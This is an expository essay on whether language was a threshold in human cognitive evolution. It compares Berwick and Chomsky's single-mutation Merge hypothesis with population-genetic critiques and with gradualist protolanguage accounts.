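# Language as a threshold capability in human cognitive evolution

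## What counts as language, and what counts as a threshold

Human language is a system of words and rules that lets a speaker express an unlimited range of thoughts in a form a listener can understand. No other living species has one. Only humans have technology that keeps building on itself from one generation to the next, and only humans cooperate in thousands with strangers. An old hypothesis holds that language made both possible, so that acquiring it was a threshold in the evolution of the human mind. Linguists, archaeologists, geneticists and psychologists still disagree about whether this is true. They also disagree about whether language arose through one or very few genetic changes, or through a long series of small steps that were each useful to the people who took them.

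A speaker of any language can tell a companion that the lion is in the third cave from the right, or that a certain nut needs two days in water and ashes before anyone eats it. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, use these examples to show what music, for all its complexity, cannot convey. No animal signal that biologists have decoded can convey such messages either. The message about the nut includes a kind of object, an action, two materials, a length of time and an order of events. It is useful only if the listener relates all of these correctly, and the listener may never have heard the sentence before.

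Animals inform each other about the world. A honeybee's dance gives its nestmates the direction and distance of food they cannot see. Japanese tits, small woodland birds, have one call for danger and another that summons flock-mates, and they produce the two in sequence when they want help mobbing a predator. But for most species such combinations are few, two calls long and mostly confined to alarm, according to Crockford, Wittig and Girard‐Buttoz (2026), in *Utterance evolution*. Chimpanzees go further, and are about twice as likely to string calls together when two things are going on at once, such as greeting another chimpanzee while feeding. Even so, Crockford and colleagues conclude that only humans have so far shown a generative system, whose rules carry over freely to new messages. Some of the animal evidence may also be weaker than it seems. Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality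 in human and animal communication*, points out that the tits' sequence could be two separate utterances, or a single fixed signal for "mob" that the birds never take apart.

### From words to recursion

A word is a spoken or signed form that a community pairs with a meaning and that each member has to learn. The community can keep adding words. In Klinedinst's example, if somebody coins the noun "grimmer", everyone immediately knows roughly what a "bad grimmer" would be. Spoken words are made of sounds that mean nothing by themselves, and most languages have fewer than fifty of these sounds.

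Syntax is the set of rules for combining words into phrases and sentences whose meaning depends on how the words are combined. In "Emma bought the book", "the" and "book" form a unit, [the book]. "Bought" combines with that unit to form [bought [the book]], and "Emma" combines with the result to form [Emma [bought [the book]]]. This nesting of units inside larger units is called hierarchical structure.

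The brackets mark groupings that people use to interpret sentences. Palazzolo (2025), in *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*, gives the example "Emma saw the pirate with binoculars", in which either Emma or the pirate may have the binoculars. The two readings have the same words in the same order and differ only in grouping. In "instinctively birds that fly swim", the adverb goes with "swim", although "fly" is closer to it. Children seem to group words early. When experimenters showed 18-month-olds a yellow bottle and asked whether they could see "another one", the children took "one" to mean a yellow bottle, not any bottle.

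The sentence about Emma can go inside another, as in [Mary thinks that [Emma bought the book]]. The result is also a sentence, so the same rule applies to it, which gives [John thinks that [Mary thinks that [Emma bought the book]]]. Applying a rule to its own output in this way is called recursion, and it lets a finite set of words and rules produce unboundedly many expressions. Every English sentence is finite, but there is no longest one, because "John thinks that" can be added to the front of any of them. In the linguist Noam Chomsky's recent theory, a single operation called Merge, which takes two items and forms the set of them, builds all of these structures.

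Palazzolo argues that hierarchy can exist without recursion, although the two regularly occur together in human languages and are easily confused. A creature could form units inside units up to some fixed depth and go no further. Humans also reach a limit in practice. Hardly anyone can follow "the rat the cat the dog chased bit escaped", although the rules of English permit it. Linguists therefore distinguish competence, what the rules in a speaker's head allow, from performance, what the speaker manages with limited memory and attention. The claim that human syntax is unbounded concerns competence, which no one can observe directly.

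### Three classes of grammar

In the 1950s Chomsky ranked grammars by the kind of memory a device needs to recognise the strings each grammar allows. Three classes matter for human language. In the table, matching numerals mark elements that depend on each other, and each pattern can be any length.

| Class of grammar | Memory required | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-state | A fixed number of internal states | 1 1 2 2 3 3 | "two boats, three accordions, six babies" |
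| Context-free | A stack, which returns the last item stored first | 1 2 3 3 2 1 | "the cat the dog chased escaped" |
| Mildly context-sensitive | Somewhat more than a stack, enough to return items in the order they went in | 1 2 3 1 2 3 | Swiss German, word for word: "we Hans the house helped paint" |

The boats and accordions come from *One model for the learning of language*, where each number word needs a noun directly after it. The cat and the Swiss German house come from Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*. To follow the cat sentence, a device stores "the cat" and then puts "the dog" on top of it. The verb "chased" removes the dog from the top, and "escaped" then removes the cat. This procedure pairs the wrong words in the Swiss German sentence, where Hans goes with "helped" and the house with "paint", so the dependencies cross. Shieber (1985)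 used the judgments of native speakers to prove that no context-free grammar generates Swiss German, and most researchers in the field now place human languages at the mildly context-sensitive level.

A finite-state device can handle a single dependency at a distance, but not an arbitrary number of dependencies nested inside one another. A child would also not get far by learning only which words tend to follow which. Fitch and Friederici retell the psychologist Willem Levelt's argument about a sentence in which fifteen words separate "woman" from its verb "seems". To track word sequences long enough to catch a mistake in that verb, a learner would need to estimate on the order of 4<sup>15</sup> probabilities, more than a billion, even on assumptions that favour the learner.

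The hierarchy has limits that matter when studying evolution. It classifies strings and ignores meaning. It also doesn't measure difficulty for a brain. For example, a list of every number in the Manhattan telephone book is a finite-state language, but no human could learn it. Malassis, Dehaene and Fagot (2020), in *Baboons (Papio papio) Process a Context-Free but Not a Context-Sensitive Grammar*, note that repeating a series in its original order may be an elementary operation that birds and rats can perform, although the general rule behind it ranks above the mirror-image one. *Universal Grammar and Biological Variation* argues that the hierarchy is of limited use even for describing human linguistic competence. Researchers still commonly use it to describe experiments on animals, and it is a fair way to state the minimum that human grammars must be able to do.

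### Capacity, languages and speech

In ordinary English, "language" covers three things that evolved or developed separately. Language capacity is the biological ability to acquire and use a full human language, and a newborn has it before knowing a word. A particular language, such as Swahili, is a system that a community learns and passes on. It can die out while its speakers' descendants keep their language capacity. Speech is one channel for language, and parrots can produce something like it without having language. Other channels include the signing of deaf communities and the drummed or whistled messages of a few hearing communities.

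Some children have the capacity for language but have not learned one. Deaf children whose families know no sign language invent their own gestures, called home sign, and Palazzolo cites findings that these gestures also have hierarchical structure.

Speech, the capacity for language, and a full language are different, so evidence for one may not be evidence for another. The shape of a fossil throat bears on speech, but an extinct people whose throats were poorly suited to producing vowels could in principle have signed. A gene that garbles articulation when damaged may have nothing to do with syntax. The capacity for language may have existed for some time before any community had built a full language with it.

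### The time available

The human lineage split from the chimpanzee lineage roughly six to seven million years ago. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old (Key 2026, *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*), which makes them older than the first known *Homo* fossils, at about 2.8 million years. *Homo erectus* had spread into Eurasia by about 1.8 million years ago. The ancestors of Neanderthals and Denisovans split from ours sometime between 800 and 500 thousand years ago (ka). Fossils with early *Homo sapiens* features appear in Africa at about 300 ka, close in time to the Middle Stone Age, a period of more varied tools and prepared stone cores. The dispersal from Africa that populated most of the rest of the world happened around 60 ka, though Martins and Boeckx point to evidence of earlier departures, back to about 120 ka.

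Since chimpanzees lack the language capacity and all living human populations have it, it must have arisen after the human and chimpanzee lineages split and before living human populations diverged. Proposed dates vary widely. Palazzolo reports that Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick put the origin of syntax between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, most likely around 80,000 years ago. Key suggests that *Homo erectus* may already have needed some form of language to teach the making of hand-axes, which began about 1.8 million years ago.

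### Three senses of threshold

A threshold is a point past which a small change in a capacity brings a large or qualitative change in what the capacity makes possible. Writers on language use the idea in at least three ways, and a claim that is true for one can be false for another.

One threshold is the passage from a finite to an unbounded set of expressions. A species with ten calls has ten messages. If it can also join any two calls in either order, it has 110, and with strings of three, 1,110. The total stays finite as long as strings have a maximum length. A single recursive rule removes that maximum. Logically, there is no halfway point between finite and unbounded, but that doesn't mean a population must cross the threshold in one biological step. Palazzolo compares counting, where, on the psychologist Susan Carey's view, the unbounded series of whole numbers grows out of older abilities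 to keep track of a few objects at a time. The practical gain is also less clear, because nobody lives long enough to use infinitely many sentences. A bounded system with a million messages might have served a band of hunters nearly as well.

Another kind of threshold is the point at which culture becomes cumulative, meaning that knowledge and technique improve over generations beyond what one person could invent. Chimpanzees pass on tool use, such as fishing for termites with a stem, but their techniques do not seem to accumulate. In models of cultural transmission, the underlying quantity is often the probability that a learner acquires a skill intact. A smooth increase in this probability can produce a change in kind, because below some value a group loses skills faster than its members improve them, and above it skills accumulate. Key cites an analysis of stone-tool complexity that dates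 human reliance on cumulative culture to about 600 ka, and takes this as a sign of complex language by then. Anyone who dates syntax to 80 ka would then have to explain how culture began to accumulate half a million years earlier.

The remaining sense of "threshold", and the most common one in discussions of AI systems, is a jump in measured performance. A score stays near zero while some underlying ability improves, then climbs steeply. The scoring method can be part of the cause. If a learner gets each step of a ten-step recipe right with probability 0.8, the whole recipe comes out right 11 per cent of the time. At 0.95 per step, it comes out right 60 per cent of the time. Scoring single steps therefore shows a modest gain, while scoring finished recipes shows a leap. Not every such leap is just an artefact, though. If the recipe removes the poison from a nut, the nut is safe to eat only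 when the whole recipe comes out right.

### Abrupt or gradual, asked twice

Whether language arose abruptly and whether its effects were abrupt are separate questions, and either answer to one is compatible with either answer to the other. People often answer both with a single date or a single word such as "revolution". "Abrupt" is also relative, because a genetic change that arises once and spreads through a population over tens of thousands of years is abrupt compared with an ability that builds up over a million years.

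Berwick and Chomsky propose that a single mutation slightly rewired the brain and supplied Merge, and that a burst of symbolic objects and new behaviour followed. Martins and Boeckx reply that the evidence for this burst has not held up, because signs of modern behaviour appear in different places at different times, and archaeologists now attribute some of them to other human species.

That reply weakens the claim about effects more than the claim about causes, because an abrupt cause may have had gradual effects. If a mutation for recursion did spread through one African population, its carriers would still have had to coin most of their words and settle their conventions. Any technology that depended on talk would have come later still, in some places and not in others. Archaeologists would then find the staggered record that they do find.

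A gradual cause can have an abrupt effect. Crockford and colleagues describe a mathematical model by Martin Nowak and David Krakauer in which a system of combined signals takes over only when the number of messages worth sending rises well above the number of single signals. Social life could therefore grow more complicated for a hundred thousand years with little change in the signals, and then combined signals could take over quickly. A slow improvement in teaching could likewise cause an abrupt shift to cumulative culture.

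In Key's account, toolmaking and communication develop together gradually, over two million years or more. Toolmaking favours better teaching, which favours better communication and the brains to support it, and these make harder tools possible. This fits the slow growth of brains and the long overlap between old and new kinds of tool. It is also hard to test, because evidence of a tool and of the ability to make it appears in the archaeological record at about the same time, whichever came first. Key concedes that much of the evidence needed to tell which came first is still missing.

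## The case for a sudden origin by one mutation

In *Why Only Us* (2016), Berwick and Chomsky make the most detailed case that a single mutation produced Merge. They propose that the mutation arose in one person in a small East African population and let that person combine concepts into structured thoughts of any complexity. On their account, it spread through the group because it was useful, and only later did people connect the new system to speech or signs.

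The proposal depends on five premises:

1. Grammar reduces to Merge. Evolution had only one operation to supply, which is little enough for one mutation.
2. Merge is all or nothing, so there were no intermediate stages for natural selection to work through.
3. Only modern humans have Merge, so it arose after our lineage separated from those of other humans.
4. Merge appeared and became universal within a short time, too short for a long series of mutations to spread.
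5. Merge first served thought. Its first carrier could benefit from it while nobody else had it.

### Merge at work

To build "bought the book", Merge first combines "the" and "book" into the set {the, book}. It then combines "bought" with that set, which gives {bought, {the, book}}. The output of the first application is an input to the second, which makes Merge recursive.

The members of a set have no order, so {the, book} and {book, the} are the same set. Berwick and Chomsky hold that people add word order only when they turn a structure into sound or signs. English speakers put a verb before its object and Japanese speakers put it after, but on this theory the verb and object form the same set in both languages.

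External Merge joins two previously separate items, as in each step of building "bought the book". In internal Merge, one of the two items is already inside the other. Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, illustrate internal Merge with the question "where are you going", which requires both kinds.

| Item added | Kind of Merge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "where", to "going" | External | {going, where} |
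| "are" | External | {are, {going, where}} |
| "you" | External | {you, {are, {going, where}}} |
| "are", from inside the set | Internal | {are, {you, {are, {going, where}}}} |
| "where", from inside the set | Internal | {where, {are, {you, {are, {going, where}}}}} |

Speakers pronounce only the outermost copy of each word, which gives "where are you going". The silent copy of "where" next to "going" stands for the destination, as "home" does in "you are going home". The outer copy makes the sentence a question about that destination.

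People can pronounce a phrase in one position and interpret it in another, which linguists call displacement. Every known language has some form of it. Older theories needed special rules for displacement, but Merge accounts for it without them because its definition allows it to use an item twice. This is an achievement of the theory, and it does not depend on any claim about evolution.

### The support for each premise

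Chomsky's early grammars were far too complicated to have come from one mutation. In 1957 he used 26 detailed rules to describe a fragment of English. Linguists later replaced such rules with fewer, more general principles, and in the 1990s Chomsky began to ask whether Merge might be enough. The boldest answer, the strong minimalist thesis, is that all of syntax follows from Merge, the demands of the mental systems for thought and sound or sign, and general principles of efficient computation. In *The Biolinguistic Program* (2010), Berwick and Chomsky called the thesis very far from established, though much more plausible than it had looked a few years earlier.

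Satık argues in *The Strong Minimalist Thesis is too strong* that syntax also contains rules about the order in which Merge applies. English speakers accept "I think that this book, Chomsky wrote" but reject "I think this book, that Chomsky wrote". On Satık's analysis, "that" adds no meaning of its own, and speakers can easily pronounce the rejected sentence. Neither meaning nor pronunciation would then explain why the sentence is bad, and evolution would have had to supply a further rule. Satık grants that linguists may be able to explain many other ordering rules through meaning, so they could yet explain this one that way too.

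Satık also reports that the linguist Ljiljana Progovac accuses Berwick and Chomsky of circularity, because they infer that syntax is simple from the fact that it evolved and then use its simplicity to explain how it evolved. Her objection would be decisive if there were no other evidence for Merge, but displacement also supports it.

Even if grammar does reduce to Merge, Merge needs something to combine. A speaker commonly knows 30,000 to 50,000 words, and Berwick and Chomsky think the concepts behind even simple ones such as "river" are unlike anything in other animals. Berwick told MIT News that there is no explanation of where these concepts come from. The theory therefore assumes a second uniquely human ingredient, which may have taken a long time to evolve.

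The claim that Merge is all or nothing rests on an argument about sentence length. To produce sentences of unlimited length, a system limited to seven-word sentences needs the same recursive rule as a system with no sentences. Berwick and Chomsky conclude that a language with only short sentences would not have been a step toward unlimited language, and that there is no reason to suppose anyone ever spoke one.

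In 2010 they placed the change between 50,000 and 100,000 years ago. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, 2014), which both co-authored, gave 70,000 to 100,000 years and added that the language capacity does not seem to have changed since. The latest possible date is based on the fact that all living populations have the same capacity. A baby from an Amazonian tribe who grew up in Boston would learn English like any other child there. The earliest possible date is based largely on a claimed burst of symbolic artifacts, which many archaeologists dispute.

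In a review of the 2016 book, Progovac notes that Berwick and Chomsky move the earliest date back further and now treat it as an open question whether Neanderthals had language. This is a large concession, because if Neanderthals inherited Merge from the ancestors they share with us, it is at least half a million years old and there was no shortage of time for it to evolve.

The premise about thought solves a problem that any single-mutation theory has. The first person with a new ability to converse would have had nobody to converse with, but an ability to plan and reason would have been useful immediately.

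Berwick and Chomsky also argue for this premise from displacement. When speakers leave out the inner copy of "where", the listener has to work out where it belongs, which is hard enough to trouble computer programs that analyse sentences. Such copies are left out in languages everywhere despite this difficulty, which suggests to Berwick and Chomsky that communication did not shape the design of languages. But they explain the missing copies partly by the effort of moving the mouth or hands. That effort arises only when someone speaks or signs, and one might also expect a system for communication to save the speaker effort by giving the listener more work.

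### Whether Merge could come in halves

Martins and Boeckx accept the definition of Merge but deny that it shows how many mutations were necessary. They use a distinction made by David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, between what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Merge is a simple description of what the brain computes, but the machinery could still need changes in many genes.

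Martins and Boeckx point out that it is also hard to imagine half of counting, or half of walking on two legs, yet nobody concludes that a single mutation produced either. They know of no case in which one mutation produced a new behaviour.

In 2010 Berwick and Chomsky offered the stickleback, a small fish, as an example of a slight genetic change with a large effect. About 10,000 years ago, a mutation in one genetic switch separated sticklebacks with pelvic spines from those without them. The example shows how quickly a population can change, but it is a poor model for Merge. The spineless lake fish lost a structure that their ocean ancestors had, and a single mutation can disable a structure far more easily than it can build a new one.

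Martins and Boeckx then apply Berwick and Chomsky's own method of inferring evolutionary steps from formal properties, and they arrive at two steps. External Merge could have come first and made nested dependencies possible, as in "the cat the dog chased escaped". Nested dependencies already exceed the finite-state patterns that suffice for the known signals of other species. Internal Merge could have come later and made possible the crossing dependencies of Swiss German, which need more memory. Thousands of years could separate the two mutations, and perhaps only the later one is unique to modern humans. Martins and Boeckx claim only that the formal theory doesn't rule this out.

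In their 2019 reply, Berwick and Chomsky reject the link between the two kinds of Merge and the classes of grammar. Chomsky's hierarchy ranks systems of rules that rewrite one string of symbols as another. Merge builds sets, which, unlike strings, have no order. Berwick and Chomsky argue that Merge therefore has no place in the hierarchy, and that the hierarchy cannot show that one kind of Merge is more complex than the other.

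They add that Martins and Boeckx have matched the kinds of Merge to the wrong patterns. In the structure for "where are you going", the two copies of "are" lie between the two copies of "where". Internal Merge produced this nested dependency. They also think external Merge is harder to carry out, because it requires searching the whole vocabulary and everything built so far, while internal Merge requires searching only one existing object.

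Berwick and Chomsky's last objection concerns simplicity. Plain Merge is set formation. External Merge also requires the two items to be separate, and Internal Merge requires one to be inside the other. Berwick and Chomsky therefore argue that Martins and Boeckx add two more complicated operations to the history and still need plain Merge at the end.

The example of "where are you going" defeats the two-step history as Martins and Boeckx proposed it. The argument about strings is more limited. A set has to become a string before anyone can hear it, and a listener needs more memory for crossing dependencies than for nested ones, whatever operation produced them. So although the hierarchy does not rank kinds of Merge, it is still relevant to the machinery for speaking and understanding.

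The argument from simplicity assumes what is in dispute. Plain set formation has the shortest definition, but that does not make it easy for a brain to develop. Early humans could perhaps have joined a new word to a phrase long before anyone could reach back into a phrase and reuse part of it. Joining new words would then have come first, despite its longer definition, because it demanded less of the brain.

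Berwick and Chomsky agree that the formal complexity of an operation need not match the number of evolutionary steps behind it, and say they never claimed otherwise. They also agree that the evolution of language must have involved many steps before Merge, and observe that neither side has proposed what these were.

The concession narrows their theory considerably. In 2010 they wrote that biological evolution might be restricted to the mutation for Merge, along with whatever the minimalist thesis could not explain. If many steps came first, the mutation completed a capacity that had been developing for a long time. The mutation would then no longer be the whole origin of language, though it could still be a threshold between bounded and unbounded expression.

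### The odds of one large step

A useful mutation starts as a single copy, and chance can eliminate it. Geneticists express its advantage as a selection coefficient, s. If s is 0.1, carriers have on average 1.1 children for every child that non-carriers have. Berwick and Chomsky cite a study of Icelandic women in which those with a rearranged stretch of chromosome 17 had about 10 per cent more children than the others, although 764 of the carriers had none.

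On a standard assumption about how family size varies, a new variant with this advantage has a 33 per cent chance of disappearing within one generation, compared with 37 per cent for a variant with no advantage. Berwick and Chomsky see this kind of luck as part of the reason language could have arisen only once.

de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, turned the single-mutation hypothesis into a mathematical model. They granted Berwick and Chomsky's premises and multiplied two probabilities: the chance that a mutation with a given advantage occurs, and the chance that it then goes to fixation, meaning that it spreads until everyone carries it.

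The model's assumptions also favoured the hypothesis. One copy of the variant was enough for the full benefit, as it must be if Merge is all or nothing. If people had needed two copies, the variant would first have had to become common by chance. The benefit also did not depend on how many others had the variant. In a version of the model where it did, as it would for an ability useful mainly in conversation, the chance of fixation fell sharply.

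For a single new copy in a population of more than a few hundred people, the chance of fixation is very nearly

1 − e<sup>−2s/(2+s)</sup>

This is about 0.49 when s is 1, meaning carriers have twice as many children as others, and about 0.09 when s is 0.1. In *Why Only Us*, Berwick and Chomsky write that a variant with a 10 per cent advantage is 99 per cent certain to survive once it has reached about 461 individuals, but the same formula gives about 48 copies. A figure near 461 is correct for an advantage of 1 per cent, so they seem to have attached it to the wrong case.

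De Boer and colleagues find that either one mutation or many could have brought language to everyone within the period that Berwick and Chomsky allow, so the time available is not evidence for one over the other. A variant with no advantage takes about 4N generations to spread to the whole population by chance, where N is the population size. For 1,500 people, that is 6,000 generations, or at least 150,000 years. Variants with a strong advantage spread far faster. Mutations with smaller advantages take longer, but several can spread at once, so their times do not add up.

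The decisive difference is how often suitable mutations occur. De Boer and colleagues use a result by the geneticist H. Allen Orr, which holds that in organisms that are already well adapted, most beneficial mutations help a little and larger benefits are exponentially rarer. With the parameter value they chose for humans, the chance that a beneficial mutation has an advantage of at least s is e<sup>−30s</sup>, so the average advantage is 1/30, or about 3 per cent.

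| Advantage (s) | Share of beneficial mutations with at least this advantage | Chance of fixation from one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 0.05 | 22 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 0.1 | 5 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 0.3 | 0.01 per cent | 23 per cent |
| 1 | about 1 in 10 trillion (10<sup>−13</sup>) | 49 per cent |

A mutation with an advantage of 1 is about five times as likely to spread to the whole population as one with an advantage of 0.1, but it is about 500 billion times as rare. A population of 15,000, the largest that de Boer and colleagues consider realistic, would have had about 60 million births in 100,000 years. Even if every baby had carried a new beneficial mutation, the chance that any of these mutations doubled its carrier's number of children would be about 1 in 180,000.

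To estimate how many steps language would have taken, de Boer and colleagues ran simulations with a population of 1,500, a typical size for a language group among modern hunter-gatherers. They drew mutations that had occurred and reached fixation, and added up their advantages until the total passed 1. A single mutation was extremely unlikely to provide the whole gain. Almost every run included at least one mutation with an advantage between 0.1 and 0.4, and the number of steps was generally not very large. The average advantage per step, calculated from the formulas, is about 0.065, which implies some 16 steps. This result also differs from the traditional picture of evolution by countless tiny changes.

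The number 30 in the formula is an extrapolation from viruses. Biologists have this kind of data only for organisms that evolve very rapidly, so de Boer and colleagues used a small sample of mutations in an RNA virus. Two ways of fitting the sample gave 37 and 53. De Boer and colleagues chose 30 to avoid biasing the result against large mutations, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how well the virus data apply to people.

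The case against a single doubling step would hold even if the number used for humans were considerably wrong. If the right number were 10, only 1 beneficial mutation in 22,000 would be that large. The estimated number of steps is much less secure, since it would fall by roughly two thirds. Both results also depend on Orr's assumptions, and very large mutations would be more common if benefits fell off more slowly than exponentially.

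### A mutation of modest effect

The simulations rule out a single mutation that provided an enormous advantage all at once, but not a single mutation for Merge that gave its carriers 5 or 10 per cent more children. In the same model, more than a fifth of beneficial mutations have an advantage of at least 5 per cent, and a single copy of a mutation with exactly that advantage has about a one in twenty chance of reaching fixation.

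In *Why Only Us*, Berwick and Chomsky call a 10 per cent advantage huge, one or two orders of magnitude above what biologists ordinarily measure in the field. They also reject "hopeful monsters", the idea that an organism can be transformed in a single generation. De Boer and colleagues set a target of 1 in their simulations to represent the enormous advantage they think the hypothesis implies, but Berwick and Chomsky's argument does not need an advantage that large. Merge could have been one of the 16 or so steps, with the others improving memory, vocabulary or speech.

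A defender who makes this reply gives up the argument from time. If a dozen other mutations could spread in the same period, its shortness is no reason to think that Merge came from only one, or that grammar must be simple enough for one mutation to supply. De Boer and colleagues likewise conclude that evolutionary reasoning gives the single-mutant theory no independent support, but they do not conclude that the theory is false.

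Their model also gives only the odds that a mutation brings a certain number of extra children, whether through sharper eyesight or through syntax. The odds that a small change in DNA would give a brain the ability to form sets are unknown.

Adding up the advantages of many mutations makes sense only if each one helped its carriers more or less independently of the rest. If several changes had to be present together before any of them was useful, the simulations would overstate the chances of a gradual origin. Berwick and Chomsky claim something of this kind when they say that nothing short of Merge would have helped. Population genetics cannot test this claim. Testing it requires finding out whether a creature with words and some way of combining them, but without unbounded syntax, would have benefited from them.

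## The case for a gradual origin through protolanguage

Gradualists hold that people benefited from words and simple ways of combining them long before anyone had unbounded syntax. Pinker and Bloom (1990) made the classic case for this view in *Natural language and natural selection*. They were arguing against Chomsky and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who had both suggested that language might be a by-product, perhaps of a larger brain or of unknown laws of growth.

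Pinker and Bloom compare language to the eye. An eye has a clear outer cover, a lens that changes focus, a pupil that adjusts to light, and a light-sensitive layer at the right distance behind the lens. Almost any other arrangement of the same tissue would form no image, so neither luck nor a general law of growth is likely to produce an eye. Natural selection can, because small improvements in sight help animals leave more descendants. Pinker and Bloom think language has the same kind of design. Word classes, word order, verb endings, pronouns and ways of putting one statement inside another work together to turn a structured thought into a single sequence of sounds, from which a listener can recover the thought.

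The argument from design works only if language has many parts. Pinker and Bloom accept that simple or repetitive shapes, such as the hexagons of a honeycomb, can arise without selection for them. Berwick and Chomsky could therefore accept the argument for eyes and reply that Merge is more like a honeycomb. The argument would still apply to vocabulary and sound systems, but it would apply to syntax only if syntax needs rules beyond Merge, as Satık argues it does.

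### The use of half a grammar

Natural selection can produce a complex organ only if the intermediate forms are useful. Critics of a gradual origin asked what use half a symbol or three quarters of a rule could be. Pinker and Bloom answer that even if a single rule can be all or nothing, a grammar can grow one rule at a time. A child could be born with the capacity for one more rule than its parents had.

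Proponents of protolanguage also point to the reduced forms of language that people use every day, such as headlines, telegrams, pidgins (makeshift languages between people with no common tongue), and the speech of tourists and toddlers. Telegrams are weak evidence, because a reader with a full grammar can restore the missing words. Kanzi, a bonobo raised among people by researchers, is a better case. According to Palazzolo, he could tell "put oil in tomato" from "put tomato in oil", although he seems to have struggled with hierarchical structure. Word order was therefore useful to an animal that probably lacked full syntax, though Kanzi learned to use it from humans who had full syntax.

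The first person with a new grammatical ability would still have had nobody who shared it. Pinker and Bloom reply that relatives often carry the same mutation, and that a listener can work out what a string such as "lion cave brother run" means without any grammar. If listeners often have to do this, anyone born able to do it more easily has an advantage.

Learning can also let an ability evolve gradually even if it is useless until complete. Pinker and Bloom cite a 1987 simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, in which a brain circuit had 20 switches and gave no benefit unless all 20 were right. If genes set every switch at random, only about one individual in a million would have the right circuit. Hinton and Nowlan instead left about half the switches for each individual to set by trial and error. An individual born with ten correct switches, and ten to learn, has about a 60 per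 cent chance of completing the circuit in a thousand tries. One born with eleven completes it about twice as fast, on average, so each additional inborn switch helps. The simulation assumes that learners know when they have succeeded. This is plausible for a conversation that suddenly works, but less so for a private operation on thoughts.

Even a small reproductive advantage can spread a variant through a population, given enough time. Pinker and Bloom cite J. B. S. Haldane's calculation that a variant whose carriers have 1 per cent more children would rise from 0.1 per cent of a population to 99.9 per cent in just over 4,000 generations, or about 100,000 years. The calculation does not include the risk that the variant is lost by chance while it is still rare.

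### Protolanguage

In 1990 the linguist Derek Bickerton proposed that language evolved in two stages. The earlier stage, protolanguage, had words but little or no syntax. Bickerton thought modern people still revert to it at times, and that it appears in pidgins, the speech of very young children and the signs of trained apes.

Bickerton thought that protolanguage turned into syntax abruptly. He also saw a sharp break between animal calls and language. In *Language and evolution*, he describes this break in terms of predication, which means naming something and then commenting on it. An utterance either does this or does not. He discusses an older proposal that an early human who found food and danger together might have blended half of the food call with half of the danger call. Such a blend would report two things without commenting on either.

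Protolanguage is compatible with a saltational account, since Berwick and Chomsky could accept that people had words for a million years before one mutation supplied Merge. Gradualists must also claim that there were useful stages between protolanguage and full syntax.

The linguist Ray Jackendoff has proposed that language evolved in nine steps whose order is only partly fixed. For example, speakers could not have built phrases before they could put words together, but they could have developed a large vocabulary before or after they began joining words.

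| Device added | Example | What a speaker can newly convey |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "lion" | Which danger it is. The speaker can also ask about a lion, or recall one that is not there |
| Pairing | "lion cave" | That the lion has something to do with the cave |
| Fixed order | "lion chase hyena" | Which animal did the chasing |
| Words for relations | "lion behind cave" | Where the lion is in relation to the cave |
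| Phrases | "old lion behind [cave near [big tree]]" | Which lion and which cave, when there are several |
| Embedded clauses | "Ana thinks that the lion has left the cave where we slept" | Whose opinion this is, and which cave, by something that happened there |

Pairing words gives the largest gain in expression for the least grammar. With ten words for animals and ten for places, a speaker can give a hundred warnings. But a listener who hears "lion cave" has to guess whether the lion is inside, was there yesterday or is on its way. Each later grammatical device removes some of this guesswork. Pinker and Bloom observe that it matters whether a path is in front of a big tree or the tree is in front of the path, and whether people can eat an animal or it can eat them. Phrases and embedded clauses express such differences, so even a small band of foragers would have had a use for them.

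Jackendoff also looks for remnants of the early stages in modern languages. Words such as "ouch" and "shh" have no grammar and don't combine with other words. Listeners use their knowledge of the world to work out how the parts of a compound noun relate, for example that a snowman is made of snow but a garbage man collects garbage. Adults who pick up a new language at work, without lessons, go through a stage in which they use no word endings or subordinate clauses and usually put the doer of an action first. Deaf children who invent home sign also tend to put the doer first. All of these people have modern brains, however, so their habits show what is easy for a modern mind, and treating those habits as evidence of early language assumes that the easy things came first.

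Progovac (2016), in *A Gradualist Scenario for Language Evolution*, starts from an even simpler grammar, with one slot for a verb and one for a noun. She finds traces of it in compounds such as "killjoy" and "crybaby". The grammar has no subjects or objects, so the form of a compound doesn't show whether the noun performs the action, as in "turntable" (a table that turns), or undergoes it, as in "turncoat" (someone who turns a coat).

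Progovac takes her method from Chomsky's own framework. Linguists who use it build "deer will eat fish" from the inside out. They begin with [eat fish], which leaves open whether the fish eats or is eaten. A second layer adds the deer as the eater, and a third adds "will". The inner layer can exist without the outer ones but not the reverse, so Progovac infers that the inner layer evolved first. But the order of building may not match the order of evolution, because a mutation that supplied Merge would have made all three layers possible at once, and speakers would still have to build the inner one first.

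Progovac also disagrees with Bickerton about whether such simple systems count as language. Bickerton excluded them partly because speakers leave out the subjects or objects that a verb seems to require. She replies that fully grammatical English does this constantly, as in "the destruction of the bridge", which leaves out who destroyed it.

### Separate words or whole messages

Bickerton, Jackendoff and Progovac assume that words came before combinations. The linguist Alison Wray proposed instead that the units of protolanguage were whole messages, and that words came from breaking them up.

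Suppose "badoka" meant "there is a lion at the cave", with no part of it meaning "lion" or "cave", and "mudoka" happened to mean "there is a hyena at the cave". A listener could notice the shared ending, take "doka" to mean the cave, and start using it in new messages.

This would make protolanguage continuous with animal calls, many of which seem to be whole messages. Klinedinst mentions a similar possibility, that two-part animal calls began as single calls that animals later reanalysed. But if every message needs its own form, the hundred warnings about ten animals and ten places would require a hundred forms instead of twenty words. The linguist Maggie Tallerman has also pointed out that accidental resemblances hinder the process as often as they help it. "Doka" would turn up in messages that had nothing to do with caves, and many messages about caves would lack it.

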